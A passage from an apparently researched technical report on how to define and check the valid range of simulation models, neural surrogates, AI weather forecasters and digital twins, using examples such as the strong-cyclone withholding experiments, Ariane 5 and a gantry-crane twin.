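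The guarantee also holds only on average. If 5 percent of cases come from a region where the band always misses the true value, overall coverage can still be 90 percent as long as the band contains the true value in 95 percent of the other cases. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025), a review, lists conformal prediction among the ways to detect inputs outside the reliable region. The simplest form of conformal prediction can't do this because its band has the same width everywhere.

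### Is every prediction an extrapolation?

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, new data almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. They cite a theorem that, for random points in a d-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d training points. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion.

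The same pattern appears in real data. In one test, a neural network described images by 512 features, some of which were then picked at random. With 10 features, 90 percent of test images from the ImageNet collection were inside the hull of about a million training images. With 20 features this fell to 26 percent, and with 30 to 1 percent. New points can fall outside the hull even when the data have few underlying causes. For example, points on a single curve that bends through many dimensions also tend to fall outside each other's hull.

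Volume in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. In a ten-dimensional ball, 65 percent of the volume lies within the outer tenth of the radius.

But image classifiers perform well on many of these test images, so falling outside the hull does not reliably indicate failure, as Balestriero and colleagues conclude. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that test images fall outside the hull but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited". Hull membership is a yes-or-no test that does not measure this extent, so it is the wrong test for a surrogate whose input is a whole weather map.

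The hull is more useful for surrogates with a few physical parameters. The 2025 review covers neural operators, networks that turn one function into another, such as an initial temperature field into a later one. For one common type, it gives typical errors of 1 to 2 percent inside the hull of the training parameters and 10 to 20 percent outside.

### Removing strong storms from the training data

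The most direct way to find out whether a surrogate works in a region is to train it without data from that region. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts global weather in six-hour steps. They trained 25 versions, five on each of five data sets:

- all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015
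- the same data without times when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Category 3 or above
- a control set of the same reduced size that kept the strong cyclones
- two sets without strong cyclones in only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic

The test set was 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5 in ERA5. The versions trained on all the data and on the control set forecast these storms fairly well. The versions trained without strong cyclones did not, and none of their forecasts reached the lowest observed pressures. When a forecast started from an already strong storm, these versions predicted that it would weaken.

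Several of the usual checks would have missed this failure. All the versions had similar accuracy for global weather. The training data also included pressures below 988 hectopascals from storms outside the tropics, so the test storms would have fallen inside a box based on global pressure. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the researchers ran the five versions trained without strong cyclones from 51 different starting states, producing 255 forecasts. Every forecast stayed above 980 hectopascals, and because they were all wrong in the same direction, the ensemble would have given a forecaster little reason for doubt.

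Skill did transfer between oceans. The versions trained without strong cyclones in one basin still predicted that storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals. On 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the versions trained without that basin's strong cyclones did about as well as those trained on all the data. Strong tropical cyclones elsewhere were useful training data, but weaker tropical cyclones and deep storms outside the tropics were not enough. Sun and colleagues explain that storms outside the tropics have a different relationship between wind and pressure.

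Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found something similar for the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024. In ERA5, the rain peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours, but the training data for that area never exceeded 33. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. After the researchers trained GraphCast further on data with rain from similar storms elsewhere capped at 30 millimetres, its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30.

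They conclude that GraphCast relied on similar storms in other regions rather than extrapolating from weaker rain in Dubai. The evidence is weaker than in the cyclone experiment, because capping the rain removed examples but also trained the model on false values, which could have suppressed heavy rain in its forecasts even if it had been able to extrapolate.

GraphCast could also be inaccurate within its global training range. For five storms outside the tropics with 90 to 100 millimetres of rain, it predicted only 30 to 60 millimetres, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 millimetres. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the rarity of such storms and partly to neural networks' tendency to smooth out small-scale detail.

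### AI and physics-based forecasts of record weather

Record-breaking weather can test an AI weather model's valid range without retraining the model. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with the physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They collected 162,751 heat records from 2020, each above the 1979–2017 maximum for its location and month. The AI models mostly did better on ordinary weather, but the ECMWF forecast was better on heat, cold and wind records at nearly all lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a value broke the record.

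In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison was unfair. An AI model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If 36 and 42 degrees are equally likely, it should predict 39 and will miss a record of 42. A single physics-based run predicts one possible outcome, so it can predict the extreme.

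Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensemble forecasts of heat in 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for the AI model WeatherNext 2. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's probabilities for records also scored 24 percent better on the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a probability.

That advantage depends partly on the reference data. The comparison used the starting state of ECMWF's own forecasts as the reference, which contains 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 are in both. When the researchers used ERA5 instead, the ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. When they used weather stations, WeatherNext 2 was ahead again, by 10 percent.

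Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with records. The 2022 results count against that expectation for heat, although Wessel and colleagues say the results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. A temperature that breaks a record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model trained on global data could predict it by applying what it learned from other places, as worked between oceans. Success with local records is therefore weak evidence that a model could predict an event with no precedent anywhere.

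Validity also varies between properties of the same storm. Chalumeau and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2, which they call FGN, predicted storm locations better than the ECMWF ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 cyclones in 2025, but tended to underestimate peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a newer system, trained partly on a dedicated cyclone database, predicts intensity better than a specialised physics-based model. If independent tests confirm this, FGN's underestimates were probably due in part to its training data. The accuracy of location forecasts can also depend on the type of track. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare tracks with sudden turns.

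### Does uncertainty rise where errors rise?

If a surrogate's uncertainty estimates were high wherever it was wrong, they would be enough to define its valid range. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (2026) explains why this matters for neural operators, which can fail badly on some inputs, such as those with much finer ripples than the training inputs, even if their scores on ordinary tests are excellent.

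Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, trained a second network to estimate how likely an input and the surrogate's prediction are to occur together. In tests on waves, fluid flow and satellite data, predictions generally had larger errors when this likelihood was low. In the wave test, this held for four different surrogate designs.

Their boundary is the median score of a small sample of training cases (32 in the wave test) minus 1.5 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, this boundary would reject about 7 percent of ordinary inputs. They describe the link between likelihood and error as heuristic, so an accepted input can still have a large error.

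Other methods estimate uncertainty from the surrogate itself. Ensembles typically need about ten training runs. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network, needs one training run but 10 to 1,000 predictions per input. The method in *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) randomises only the first stage of the network. The paper reports error bands that follow the actual errors more closely than those from ensembles or ordinary dropout, including for airflow around cars with unfamiliar shapes. In *Direct Learning of Calibration-Aware Uncertainty for Neural PDE Surrogates* (2026), learned uncertainty was also concentrated where errors were high, at least for predictions one step ahead.

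Estimated uncertainty often rises with error, at least for the kinds of change that researchers have tested. The cyclone experiment is a reason not to rely on this when a whole phenomenon is missing from the training data. For now, it seems best to use the estimates to decide which predictions to check first, and to measure the error with new simulation runs.

### How to publish and test a surrogate's range

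Errors outside the training range can differ between surrogates trained on the same data. *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (2026) tested surrogates of flexible robot arms on designs up to 20 percent outside the training range, with 1,000 designs in each of four bands. One network's error levelled off as the designs moved further from the training range, and it was the most accurate on the furthest designs. A publisher therefore has to test each surrogate, and the cyclone experiment is a good example of how to do it.

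1. Name the version of the simulation and state its own domain of validity. Divide the user's tolerance between the simulation and the surrogate.
2. Publish the training inputs themselves as well as their ranges, so that users can find gaps.
3. Before training, choose regions to withhold. Include an outer band, a gap in the middle, an unusual combination of values and a complete phenomenon, such as every run in which the flow becomes turbulent.
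4. For each region, train one version without it and a control version without the same number of runs chosen at random from elsewhere. If only the first version fails in the region, the cause is the missing region rather than the smaller data set.
5. Test each version at 59 random conditions in its withheld region. If all 59 errors are within tolerance, the 59-run rule for reactor codes gives 95 percent confidence that the version is accurate enough in at least 95 percent of the region. Report each property of interest separately.
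6. Apply the chosen boundary method to the same conditions and count the large errors that it accepts. Adjust its limit if necessary, then check the new limit on a different withheld region.
7. Train the final surrogate on all the runs and test it on new ones. List any withheld region where the earlier version failed, because the final surrogate may fail in the same way on phenomena that its training data lack.
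8. Program both boundaries into the software. If an input is outside the surrogate's boundary but inside the simulation's, the software can run the simulation instead. If it is outside the simulation's boundary, running the simulation doesn't solve the problem, and the user needs new measurements or a separate argument for extrapolating.

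## Reusing and combining models with declared ranges

A model's builder usually knows more about its limits than the documentation records, such as which effects it leaves out and which tests it failed. Someone who takes the model from a library knows the new use, which the builder may never have considered. Judging whether the model is valid for that use requires both kinds of knowledge. Malak and Paredis warn that without the builder's knowledge, validating an existing model can cost as much as developing a similar one from scratch.

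A list of assumptions only partly solves this. In *Foundations of Validating Reusable Behavioral Models in Engineering Design Problems*, Malak and Paredis (2004) point out that modellers often assume a quantity is exactly zero, knowing that the model still works if the quantity is small. The modeller can judge how small is small enough, but a user from another field may not be able to. Malak and Paredis therefore want modellers to state a set of conditions and an upper bound on the model's error under those conditions.

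### The Ariane 5 failure

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software reused from Ariane 4 in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One routine aligned the system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. Earlier Ariane rockets needed this extra running time to restart an interrupted countdown quickly, but Ariane 5 did not.

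The routine calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity, and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 had a much higher horizontal velocity early in its flight than Ariane 4, so the value was too large, the conversion failed, and the unit shut down. Its backup, which ran the same software, had just shut down for the same reason.

Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, believing that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For horizontal bias, this belief was wrong on Ariane 5's trajectory. The Board found no justification in the source code for leaving the three variables unprotected. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification,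 so a reviewer could not have found the conflict by comparing the code with the specification.

A model's range assumption can fail in the same way as the inertial software's did, although that software was not a simulation. The Board wants to require a declaration of operating limits for every mission-critical device, and says one would have helped reveal the mismatch. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would also have exposed the fault. Engineers did simulate complete flights, but with software substitutes for the two inertial units, so the faulty conversion never ran.

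### A library of models and frames

Van Mierlo and colleagues propose a library of models, validity frames, and relations that specify which frames apply to which models. The relations also store the conditions found by experiment, such as the voltage limit for Ohm's law at a given temperature. All four of their resistor models have the same electrical and thermal connections, so a program can replace one with another without changing the rest of the circuit.

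The library has to change as engineers revise its models. *Validity frame-enabled model-based engineering processes* (2024) describes how models and frames can evolve together, using a simulation test bench for a one-tenth-scale racing car. The process produces a lightweight library of related model variants and their frames.

A model's validity frame has to be rechecked for each new variant. If an engineer simplifies a model of the small car by leaving out tyre slip, the old limit on cornering speed may be too high. The measurements behind that limit still describe the car, so the engineer can find a new limit by comparing the simpler model with them. If the engineer adds detail instead, the model may work at higher speeds, but confirming this would take new measurements.

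Frames can also reduce testing. Van Acker and colleagues demonstrated this for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Their method checks which tests each component has already completed, from pure simulation to real hardware, and plans the rest. It also uses the ranges in the frames to generate random inputs, inputs near the boundaries and deliberate faults. In one random test, the output of a safety function left its guaranteed range three times.

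Errors in the frames carry over to the generated tests. One frame in the cruise-control example divides the distance to the vehicle ahead into classes of 0 to 25 metres and 26 to 100 metres, so a distance of 25.5 metres belongs to neither. A test generator that picked values from each class would never cover that distance.

The researchers expect large savings but leave measuring them to future work. They acknowledge that the method moves effort into design, so it is worthwhile mainly when engineers reuse components. Skipping a repeat test is safe only if the original test covered the new conditions. Ariane's inertial units had passed environmental tests more severe than Ariane 5 required, but nobody had tested them with Ariane 5's trajectory.

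### Discarding designs that the models cannot judge

In an automated design search, a program generates many candidate designs, simulates each one and ranks the results. Van Mierlo and colleagues give the example of a high-pass filter, a circuit that lets high-frequency signals through and weakens low-frequency ones. The filter contains a resistor, a capacitor and an inductor, and the program looks for the best combination of components.

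For each candidate, the program can compare the simulated voltage, frequency and temperature at every component with that component's frame. If the resistor's voltage is above the limit for Ohm's law, the candidate's score is unreliable, but the circuit might still be good. The program should simulate it again with a more detailed resistor model and discard it only if no model in the library covers those conditions. The frame also has to match the type of signal. The limit for Ohm's law came from direct-current tests, but a filter carries alternating current, so the program needs a tested frequency range too.

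Frame checks are especially important in automated search because the program selects designs with high scores, and a model's error can make a design's score too high. For example, a search for the shortest heat exchanger would favour designs that operate in conditions where its formula overestimates heat transfer.

In *Validity Frames for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Biglari, Denil and Gomes use a simulated car suspension to show that a design can be the best choice over a narrower range than the one in which its model is treated as valid. Of four spring stiffnesses, 12,000 newtons per metre was best at low speeds, 35,000 was best at high speeds, and 22,000 was the best compromise for speeds from 10 to 70 metres per second. They treat the model as valid at all these speeds.

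The upper limit for the 12,000 spring is given as both 25 and 45 metres per second. The scores support the lower figure, because the 22,000 spring does better at every tested speed from 25 metres per second upwards. A library should therefore store the conditions used in the search along with the winning design.

### Contracts between connected models

When one model's output becomes another's input, engineers have to check that the two ranges fit together. They can write each range as an *assume-guarantee contract*, a pair (A, G). The assumption A describes the conditions that a component needs from its surroundings, and the guarantee G describes what it then delivers. If B is the set of behaviours that the component allows, it satisfies the contract when

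A ∩ B ⊆ G,

which means that every behaviour possible under the assumption also meets the guarantee. For a simulation model, A contains the conditions in which it is valid and G contains its accuracy.

Suppose a flow model calculates the Reynolds number in a water pipe from the pump's flow rate, and the Dittus-Boelter formula uses that number to calculate heat transfer.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
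|---|---|---|
| Flow model | The pump delivers 4 to 20 litres per minute | The calculated Reynolds number is between 4,000 and 20,000, and the true value is within 5 percent of it |
| Heat-transfer formula | The true Reynolds number is at least 10,000 | The Nusselt number is within 25 percent of the true value |

Each contract is acceptable separately, but the flow model can supply Reynolds numbers as low as 4,000 to a formula that is valid only at 10,000 or above. A program can detect this before anyone runs the simulation. The engineer could replace the formula with Gnielinski's, which covers lower Reynolds numbers, or restrict the pump to flows that keep the Reynolds number at 10,000 or above.

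If the formula needs a Reynolds number of at least 10,000 and the flow model calculates it as 1,000 times the flow rate in litres per minute, the flow rate has to be at least about 10.53 litres per minute. At 10 litres per minute, the true Reynolds number could be 5 percent below the calculated value, or 9,500. With the higher minimum, a user of the combined model only has to check the flow rate to know that the Reynolds number is high enough. Any condition that the flow model does not guarantee, such as a smooth pipe, remains an assumption of the combined model.

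Malak and Paredis (2004) give a general rule for such cases, which is that a prediction holds only where the contexts of the model and all its inputs overlap. If the flow model is valid for water between 10 and 60 degrees Celsius and the formula between 20 and 90, the combined prediction is valid only between 20 and 60, so a decision about a pipe at 15 degrees would need another model.

### Why valid parts can make an invalid whole

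Even when the ranges fit, errors can add up. In the pipe example, an error of 5 percent in the Reynolds number changes the Nusselt number by about 4 percent. The formula's own error can be up to 25 percent, so the total can reach about 30 percent. A user with a tolerance of 25 percent could not rely on the combination, even though each part stays within its guaranteed error.

Feedback can make errors much larger. Suppose one model calculates the heat released by a chemical reaction from its temperature, and another calculates the temperature from the heat. If each extra degree releases enough heat to add another 0.9 degrees, an initial error of 1 degree grows to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10 degrees. Testing each model separately on measured inputs would miss this, because a model's errors would never return to it through the other model.

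The parts may also affect each other in ways the combined model leaves out. A 250-ohm resistor with 48 volts across it gives off about 9 watts of heat, which could warm a nearby capacitor beyond the temperature range in its frame. If the simulation sets the capacitor's surroundings to room temperature, the capacitor will still pass its frame check.

Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026), in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, reviewed five ways of assessing the credibility of simulations, including NASA's standard and a European Commission regulation for automated vehicles. They found that all five were designed for standalone models and that none provides a systematic way to assess a combination of models. Test data for the whole combination are often unavailable, particularly early in a design or when suppliers cannot share them.

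Barbedienne and colleagues suggest measuring how much each submodel affects the outputs that matter for a decision, while keeping every submodel inside its own validation domain. One existing technique, the Morris method, changes one parameter at a time from several random starting points. With 20 parameters and 10 starting points, it takes 210 runs. But it ranks individual parameters, and they explain that this does not directly show how important a whole submodel is.

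Such an analysis can help engineers decide which submodel to improve first, but it cannot reveal an interaction that is missing from the simulation, such as the resistor heating the capacitor. Finding such an interaction requires testing the assembled system, which is also why reactor analysts use integral tests.

### Choosing a simulation for each driving test

Developers of automated vehicles may have too many simulated test cases for experts to choose suitable models for each one. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* proposes using contracts to automate much of the choice. Each test case has a specific traffic scenario and a pass criterion. The contract's assumption comes from the scenario, and its guarantee comes from the accuracy needed to judge the criterion.

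A program combines the contracts of the available models and compares the result with the test's contract. It accepts a set-up that covers all the test's conditions and meets its accuracy requirement. If several set-ups qualify, it can choose the one that needs the least computing. For example, a simple "bicycle" model of a car might replace a detailed model with many moving parts. If no set-up qualifies, the program can calculate what a missing model would have to guarantee.

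Setting the required accuracy is difficult. One suggestion in the paper is that the test result should be the same for every value within the allowed error. Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from a cyclist, and the simulation gives 2.3 metres. The car passes if the error is at most 0.2 metres, but if the error could be 0.5 metres, the true distance might be only 1.8 metres. The required accuracy therefore depends on the simulation result, which is not known in advance. A practical solution would be to run the less demanding set-up first and repeat only the unclear cases with a more accurate one.

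The researchers have not yet shown that the method works with real model libraries. The method needs a well-defined contract for every model and test, and it assumes that connecting the models adds no new effects, which the researchers acknowledge is not always true.

### What model files record about validity

Companies often exchange models as compiled files in the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) format, which lets a supplier deliver a working model without revealing its equations. The file lists each variable's type and can include its unit, minimum and maximum, so software can check whether two models' units and ranges match.

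A minimum and maximum for each variable can describe only a rectangular region, and the basic format has no field for a tolerance or for the tested conditions behind the limits. A supplier can enclose documents, but software cannot easily check a model against them. If the equations are hidden, users also cannot calculate the size of a neglected term, as they can for a pendulum.

Two variables can have the same type and unit but different meanings. One model might output a pipe's wall temperature in degrees Celsius while the next expects the water temperature in the same unit. Mahmood (2013), in *A Verification Framework for Component Based Modeling and Simulation*, found that the Base Object Model format lacked the information needed to check meaning and behaviour. Uhrmacher, Frazier and colleagues (2023), in *Context, Composition, Automation, and Communication*, call for better ways to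 record a simulation study's research questions, assumptions and requirements, so that others can interpret and reuse its models.

Van Acker and colleagues built validity frames for a cruise control system, but left it to future work to link each experiment to the property it validates. Without that link, someone reusing a model can see that it passed a test but may not know which property the test validated.

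### Should the builder or the user set the limits?

Malak and Paredis object to letting developers decide where others may use a model. Developers can list only the uses they have thought of and investigated, so a strict limit also blocks valid uses that nobody anticipated. Developers also don't know how much error a user can tolerate. A rough model may be good enough to compare early concepts but not to settle the final dimensions. Malak and Paredis argue that users should make the final judgement about validity because they make the decisions that rely on the model and bear the consequences. Users would base that judgement on knowledge that developers share in a form computers can interpret.

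A strong objection to treating a developer's range as a prohibition is that the model may be accurate enough for some users outside it. Suppose a developer approves the Dittus-Boelter formula only above a Reynolds number of 10,000. A user working at 6,000 who can tolerate 25 percent error might reasonably accept it after checking it against Gnielinski's formula and published measurements. If the developer gave only the limit, the user would have to reject the formula or repeat the developer's work.

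The main reply is that users may not understand the evidence well enough to judge it. They may also want a particular answer, especially if a new model would delay their project. *Columbia*'s analysts had Crater's test results and still drew a reassuring conclusion. A declared limit at least makes users notice that they are leaving the tested range. Biglari and Denil point out that users without documented limits risk applying a model in unsuitable conditions.

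The best solution is to publish both the limits and the evidence. The limits should apply by default, and anyone who wants to exceed them should have to explain in writing why the model is still accurate enough for the new use. The developer should give the reason for each limit. If the model failed a test just beyond the limit, the user needs a different model or a looser tolerance. If testing stopped there, a few new measurements might extend the range, and the user can add them to the library.

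Publishing the evidence for a model's declared range is harder when the supplier wants to protect its designs. Barbedienne and colleagues warn that credibility assessments rely largely on what suppliers report about their own models, and that there are few ways to verify those reports independently. A supplier could still publish the tested conditions and errors without revealing the equations. If it refuses, users can run the compiled model under conditions where they have their own measurements, and should otherwise stay within the supplier's declared range.

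## Checking during operation that a digital twin is still valid

A digital twin that passes its tests before delivery can later become invalid, because the system it represents wears out or is repaired, or because the system's surroundings change. Operators therefore need checks that run while the system operates and show when to stop relying on the twin.

### Range checks and discrepancy checks

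A range check compares current conditions with the twin's declared domain of validity. The acceptor in an experimental frame and boundary methods for surrogate models make the same kind of comparison. A discrepancy check compares the twin's predictions with measurements from the system. Either check can pass while the other fails.

Suppose a harbour crane's twin predicts how far a hanging container will swing. The tolerance is 5 centimetres, and the declared domain covers wind speeds up to 8 metres per second.

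| Range check | Discrepancy check | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Wind 4 m/s, error 2 cm | The twin is usable in conditions like these |
| Passes | Fails | Wind 4 m/s, error 9 cm | The crane has changed, a sensor is faulty, or the declared domain omits a condition that matters |
| Fails | Passes | Wind 11 m/s, error 3 cm | The domain may be wider than declared, or two errors may be cancelling, so one result is not enough to extend it |
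| Fails | Fails | Wind 11 m/s, error 12 cm | The twin is outside its domain, and the operator needs another model or a safe fallback |

In the last case, recalibrating the twin would be a mistake. The crane may be unchanged, and parameters fitted to a strong wind could make the twin worse in calm weather.

An operator can do a range check before relying on a prediction, but can do a discrepancy check only once the outcome is known. If a twin predicts that a bearing will last another month, the operator can't compare that prediction with the outcome for weeks.

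### Using normal operation as the experiment

Operators of a working system can rarely stop it to run validation experiments. Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, treat its normal operation as the experiment instead. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Log the control signals and measurements from a stretch of operation. For a machine that repeats a routine, this can be one cycle. For a continuous process, it can be the last five minutes.
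2. Simulate the same stretch with the same control signals. Repeat the simulation with slightly different values for any uncertain inputs, such as the starting position.
3. Calculate validation metrics, which measure the distance between the simulated and measured records.
4. Compare each metric with a threshold. If the twin passes, continue using it.
5. If it fails, estimate its parameters again from the logged data and repeat the comparison.
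6. If no parameter values restore the agreement, assume that the structure of the system has changed and look for a different model.

The first five steps were tested on a laboratory gantry crane about half a metre high. Its controller uses the twin's model to plan a sideways movement that leaves the container swinging as little as possible, and the crane then follows the plan. Each movement is one experiment, during which the cart's position and speed and the angle of the rope are measured.

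The researchers wanted to imitate worn bearings, which would lower the cart's top speed. Tightening the cart's screws had a similar effect, but they couldn't return the screws to exactly their original setting. They therefore left the crane unchanged and raised the cart's top speed in the simulation, normally 0.281 metres per second, by 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent, with 10 runs at each setting.

They compared five metrics. The root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large errors. The two versions of the normalised Euclidean distance divide each error by the spread of the repeated simulations. The average and maximum relative errors divide each error by the predicted value.

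| Metric | Smallest fault detected from position | From speed | From rope angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Mean normalised distance | 10% | 10% | Unreliable below 20% |
| Total normalised distance | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Average relative error | 2% | 5% | Unreliable |
| Maximum relative error | Unreliable | Larger faults only | Larger faults only |

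The average relative error of the position was the most sensitive test, but the same metric was no use for the rope angle, so the best metric depends on the quantity measured.

Mertens and Denil had not seen this in an earlier trial in simulation, where they gave the twin a rope length wrong by up to 10 percent and all the metrics rose with the size of the fault. One likely reason for the difference is that raising the simulated top speed also changed the planned movement, and each movement may need its own threshold. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about worn bearings, because the crane itself never changed.

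Recalibration worked less well than detection. Over the 50 runs with a fault, the crane's top speed averaged 0.282 metres per second and varied by only 0.0003. The estimates of that speed averaged 0.294 when the search started from the planned top speed. The paper reports this as an overestimate of 2.4 percent, but the difference between its averages is about 4 percent. Starting the search 10 percent lower gave an average of 0.279, about 1 percent too low.

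Variation around those averages is a bigger problem, because an operator would normally recalibrate from the single run that raised the alarm. With the higher starting point, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.024 metres per second, or 8.5 percent of the true value. Recalibrating could therefore leave a larger error than the 2 or 5 percent fault that triggered it. The researchers acknowledge that an operator could read the top speed from the log. That would be better here, but most parameters, such as friction, can't be read directly.

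### Setting the threshold

For the crane, the threshold for each metric was the highest value in 10 normal runs. If the runs are independent and nothing changes, the next normal run is as likely as any of those 10 to have the highest value, so it has a 1 in 11 chance (about 9 percent) of exceeding the threshold. A crane making 100 movements a day would average about nine false alarms daily from each metric. Setting the threshold from 99 normal runs would reduce this to one a day.

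An operator can also wait for several failures in a row. Suppose 1 in 11 normal runs exceeds the threshold, a certain fault raises this to 60 percent, and runs are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Average runs between false alarms | Average runs to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One run above the threshold | 11 | 1.7 |
| Two in a row | 132 | 4.4 |
| Three in a row | 1,463 | 9.1 |

At 100 movements a day, requiring three failures in a row reduces false alarms to about one every two weeks and usually still detects the fault the same day. The delay is worth accepting for slow wear, but not for a fault that could drop a container on the next run.

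Some small faults never raise the error of a single run far above normal. A cumulative-sum test can detect them by adding up how much each run's error exceeds an allowance, resetting the total to zero whenever it would turn negative. Suppose the error is normally 1 millimetre, the allowance is 1.5, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 4. A fault that raises the error to a steady 2 millimetres adds 0.5 per run, so starting from zero, it triggers the alarm on the eighth run.

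In their review *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out that tests based on prediction error can react late, because the error may rise only after conditions have changed. Tests that monitor the inputs can react sooner. But a change in the inputs doesn't show that the twin has become inaccurate, so the operator still has to compare its predictions with measurements.

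A threshold based on normal runs detects change, which does not always make the twin invalid. If the crane's position error grows from 1 millimetre to 3, the change may be obvious, but the twin is still valid for a user with a tolerance of 10. It seems best to use two limits, with a warning when the error is unusual and a stop when it reaches the tolerance. Mertens and Denil describe earlier work on manufacturing twins that used separate warning and failure thresholds.

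The tolerance can be hard to set if the twin's predictions feed into automatic decisions. Chen and colleagues warn that a model's average error may be only weakly related to how well the whole system performs. Updating the model may also make a threshold unsuitable.

### How recalibration can hide a fault

In the crane procedure, the check ends once new parameter values make the model match the data again. This is reasonable if only a parameter has changed, but a wrong model can also match the data after recalibration.

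Suppose a twin calculates a cart's speed as the commanded speed times a constant, initially 1. A brake then starts to drag and reduces the cart's speed by 0.02 metres per second, whatever the command. In normal work the command is always 0.20 metres per second, so the measured speed falls to 0.18. Recalibration changes the constant to 0.9, and the twin again matches the measured speed exactly.

If the operator later commands a slow movement at 0.05 metres per second, the twin predicts 0.045 but the real speed is 0.03, so the prediction is 50 percent too high. The discrepancy check did not detect this because the cart had moved at only one speed since the fault began. Recalibration also removed the alarm that might have led someone to inspect the brake.

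More operating data alone may not show why a digital twin disagrees with its system because, as Chen and colleagues explain, a changed parameter and a wrong model structure can produce the same mismatch. During design, engineers can choose experiments that cover the whole intended range, but during operation they get evidence only about the conditions the system happens to run in.

A single slow test run during maintenance could reveal the brake fault. Operators can also set physical limits on each parameter and keep a history of its values. A constant that falls at every recalibration is a reason to inspect the machine, even if the twin passes every check in between.

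The recalibrated twin needs validation too. One design in Chen and colleagues' review keeps one model in service and updates an idle copy, which replaces the live model only after passing a test on new data. This prevents a bad update from immediately affecting decisions. In the brake example, however, the copy would pass even if it were wrong at other speeds, because the new data would come from the same speed as the recalibration data. Earlier measurements at other speeds can't test the copy either, because they describe the cart before the fault.

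### Switching models while the system runs

If conditions leave one model's domain, another model may still be valid. In Biglari and Denil's 2023 lane-change study, the choice of model depends on whether another driver is signalling. They arrange the models in a decision tree before the car drives, so the program only has to follow the branches.

If nobody is signalling, the program can choose between two fast models, one that includes acceleration and one that doesn't. If a driver is signalling, it needs a much slower model that simulates how every car decides to change lanes.

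The published pseudocode chooses between the two models that need little computation by running both and selecting the simpler one if they lead to the same decision. As written, this saves no computing time, because the program has already run the more detailed model. The saving comes from comparing the models in advance and storing the conditions under which their decisions agree, which Biglari and Denil did in earlier work.

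The program also discards any model that can't finish in time. If the slow model is the only valid one and misses its deadline, the car needs a cautious default, such as staying in its lane and slowing down. The indicator light is also an imperfect guide, because a car that changes lanes without signalling would pass the range check. Only a discrepancy check on its movement could reveal the problem.

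### Which properties to prove and which to monitor

Some properties of a twin don't need monitoring because engineers can prove them beforehand. In *A System-of-Systems Case Study for the Verification of Composed Digital Twins*, Khedr, Xu and colleagues (2026) sort the properties of a greenhouse system by the evidence each one needs. Each plant pot has a twin that predicts soil moisture and recommends when to water. A shared model supplies the temperature, humidity and light values.

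| Evidence | When engineers obtain it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static proof | Before operation, from the program | Calculated moisture always stays between 0 and 100 |
| Run-time assertion | At each step of operation | The temperature stays between −10 and 50 degrees |
| Trace comparison | From records of the twin and the real pot | Calculated and real moisture differ by no more than a set amount |

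Proving that the calculated moisture stays between 0 and 100 helps find programming errors, but a twin with this property could still report 80 for a dry pot. Testing the twin's validity requires comparing it with the real pot.

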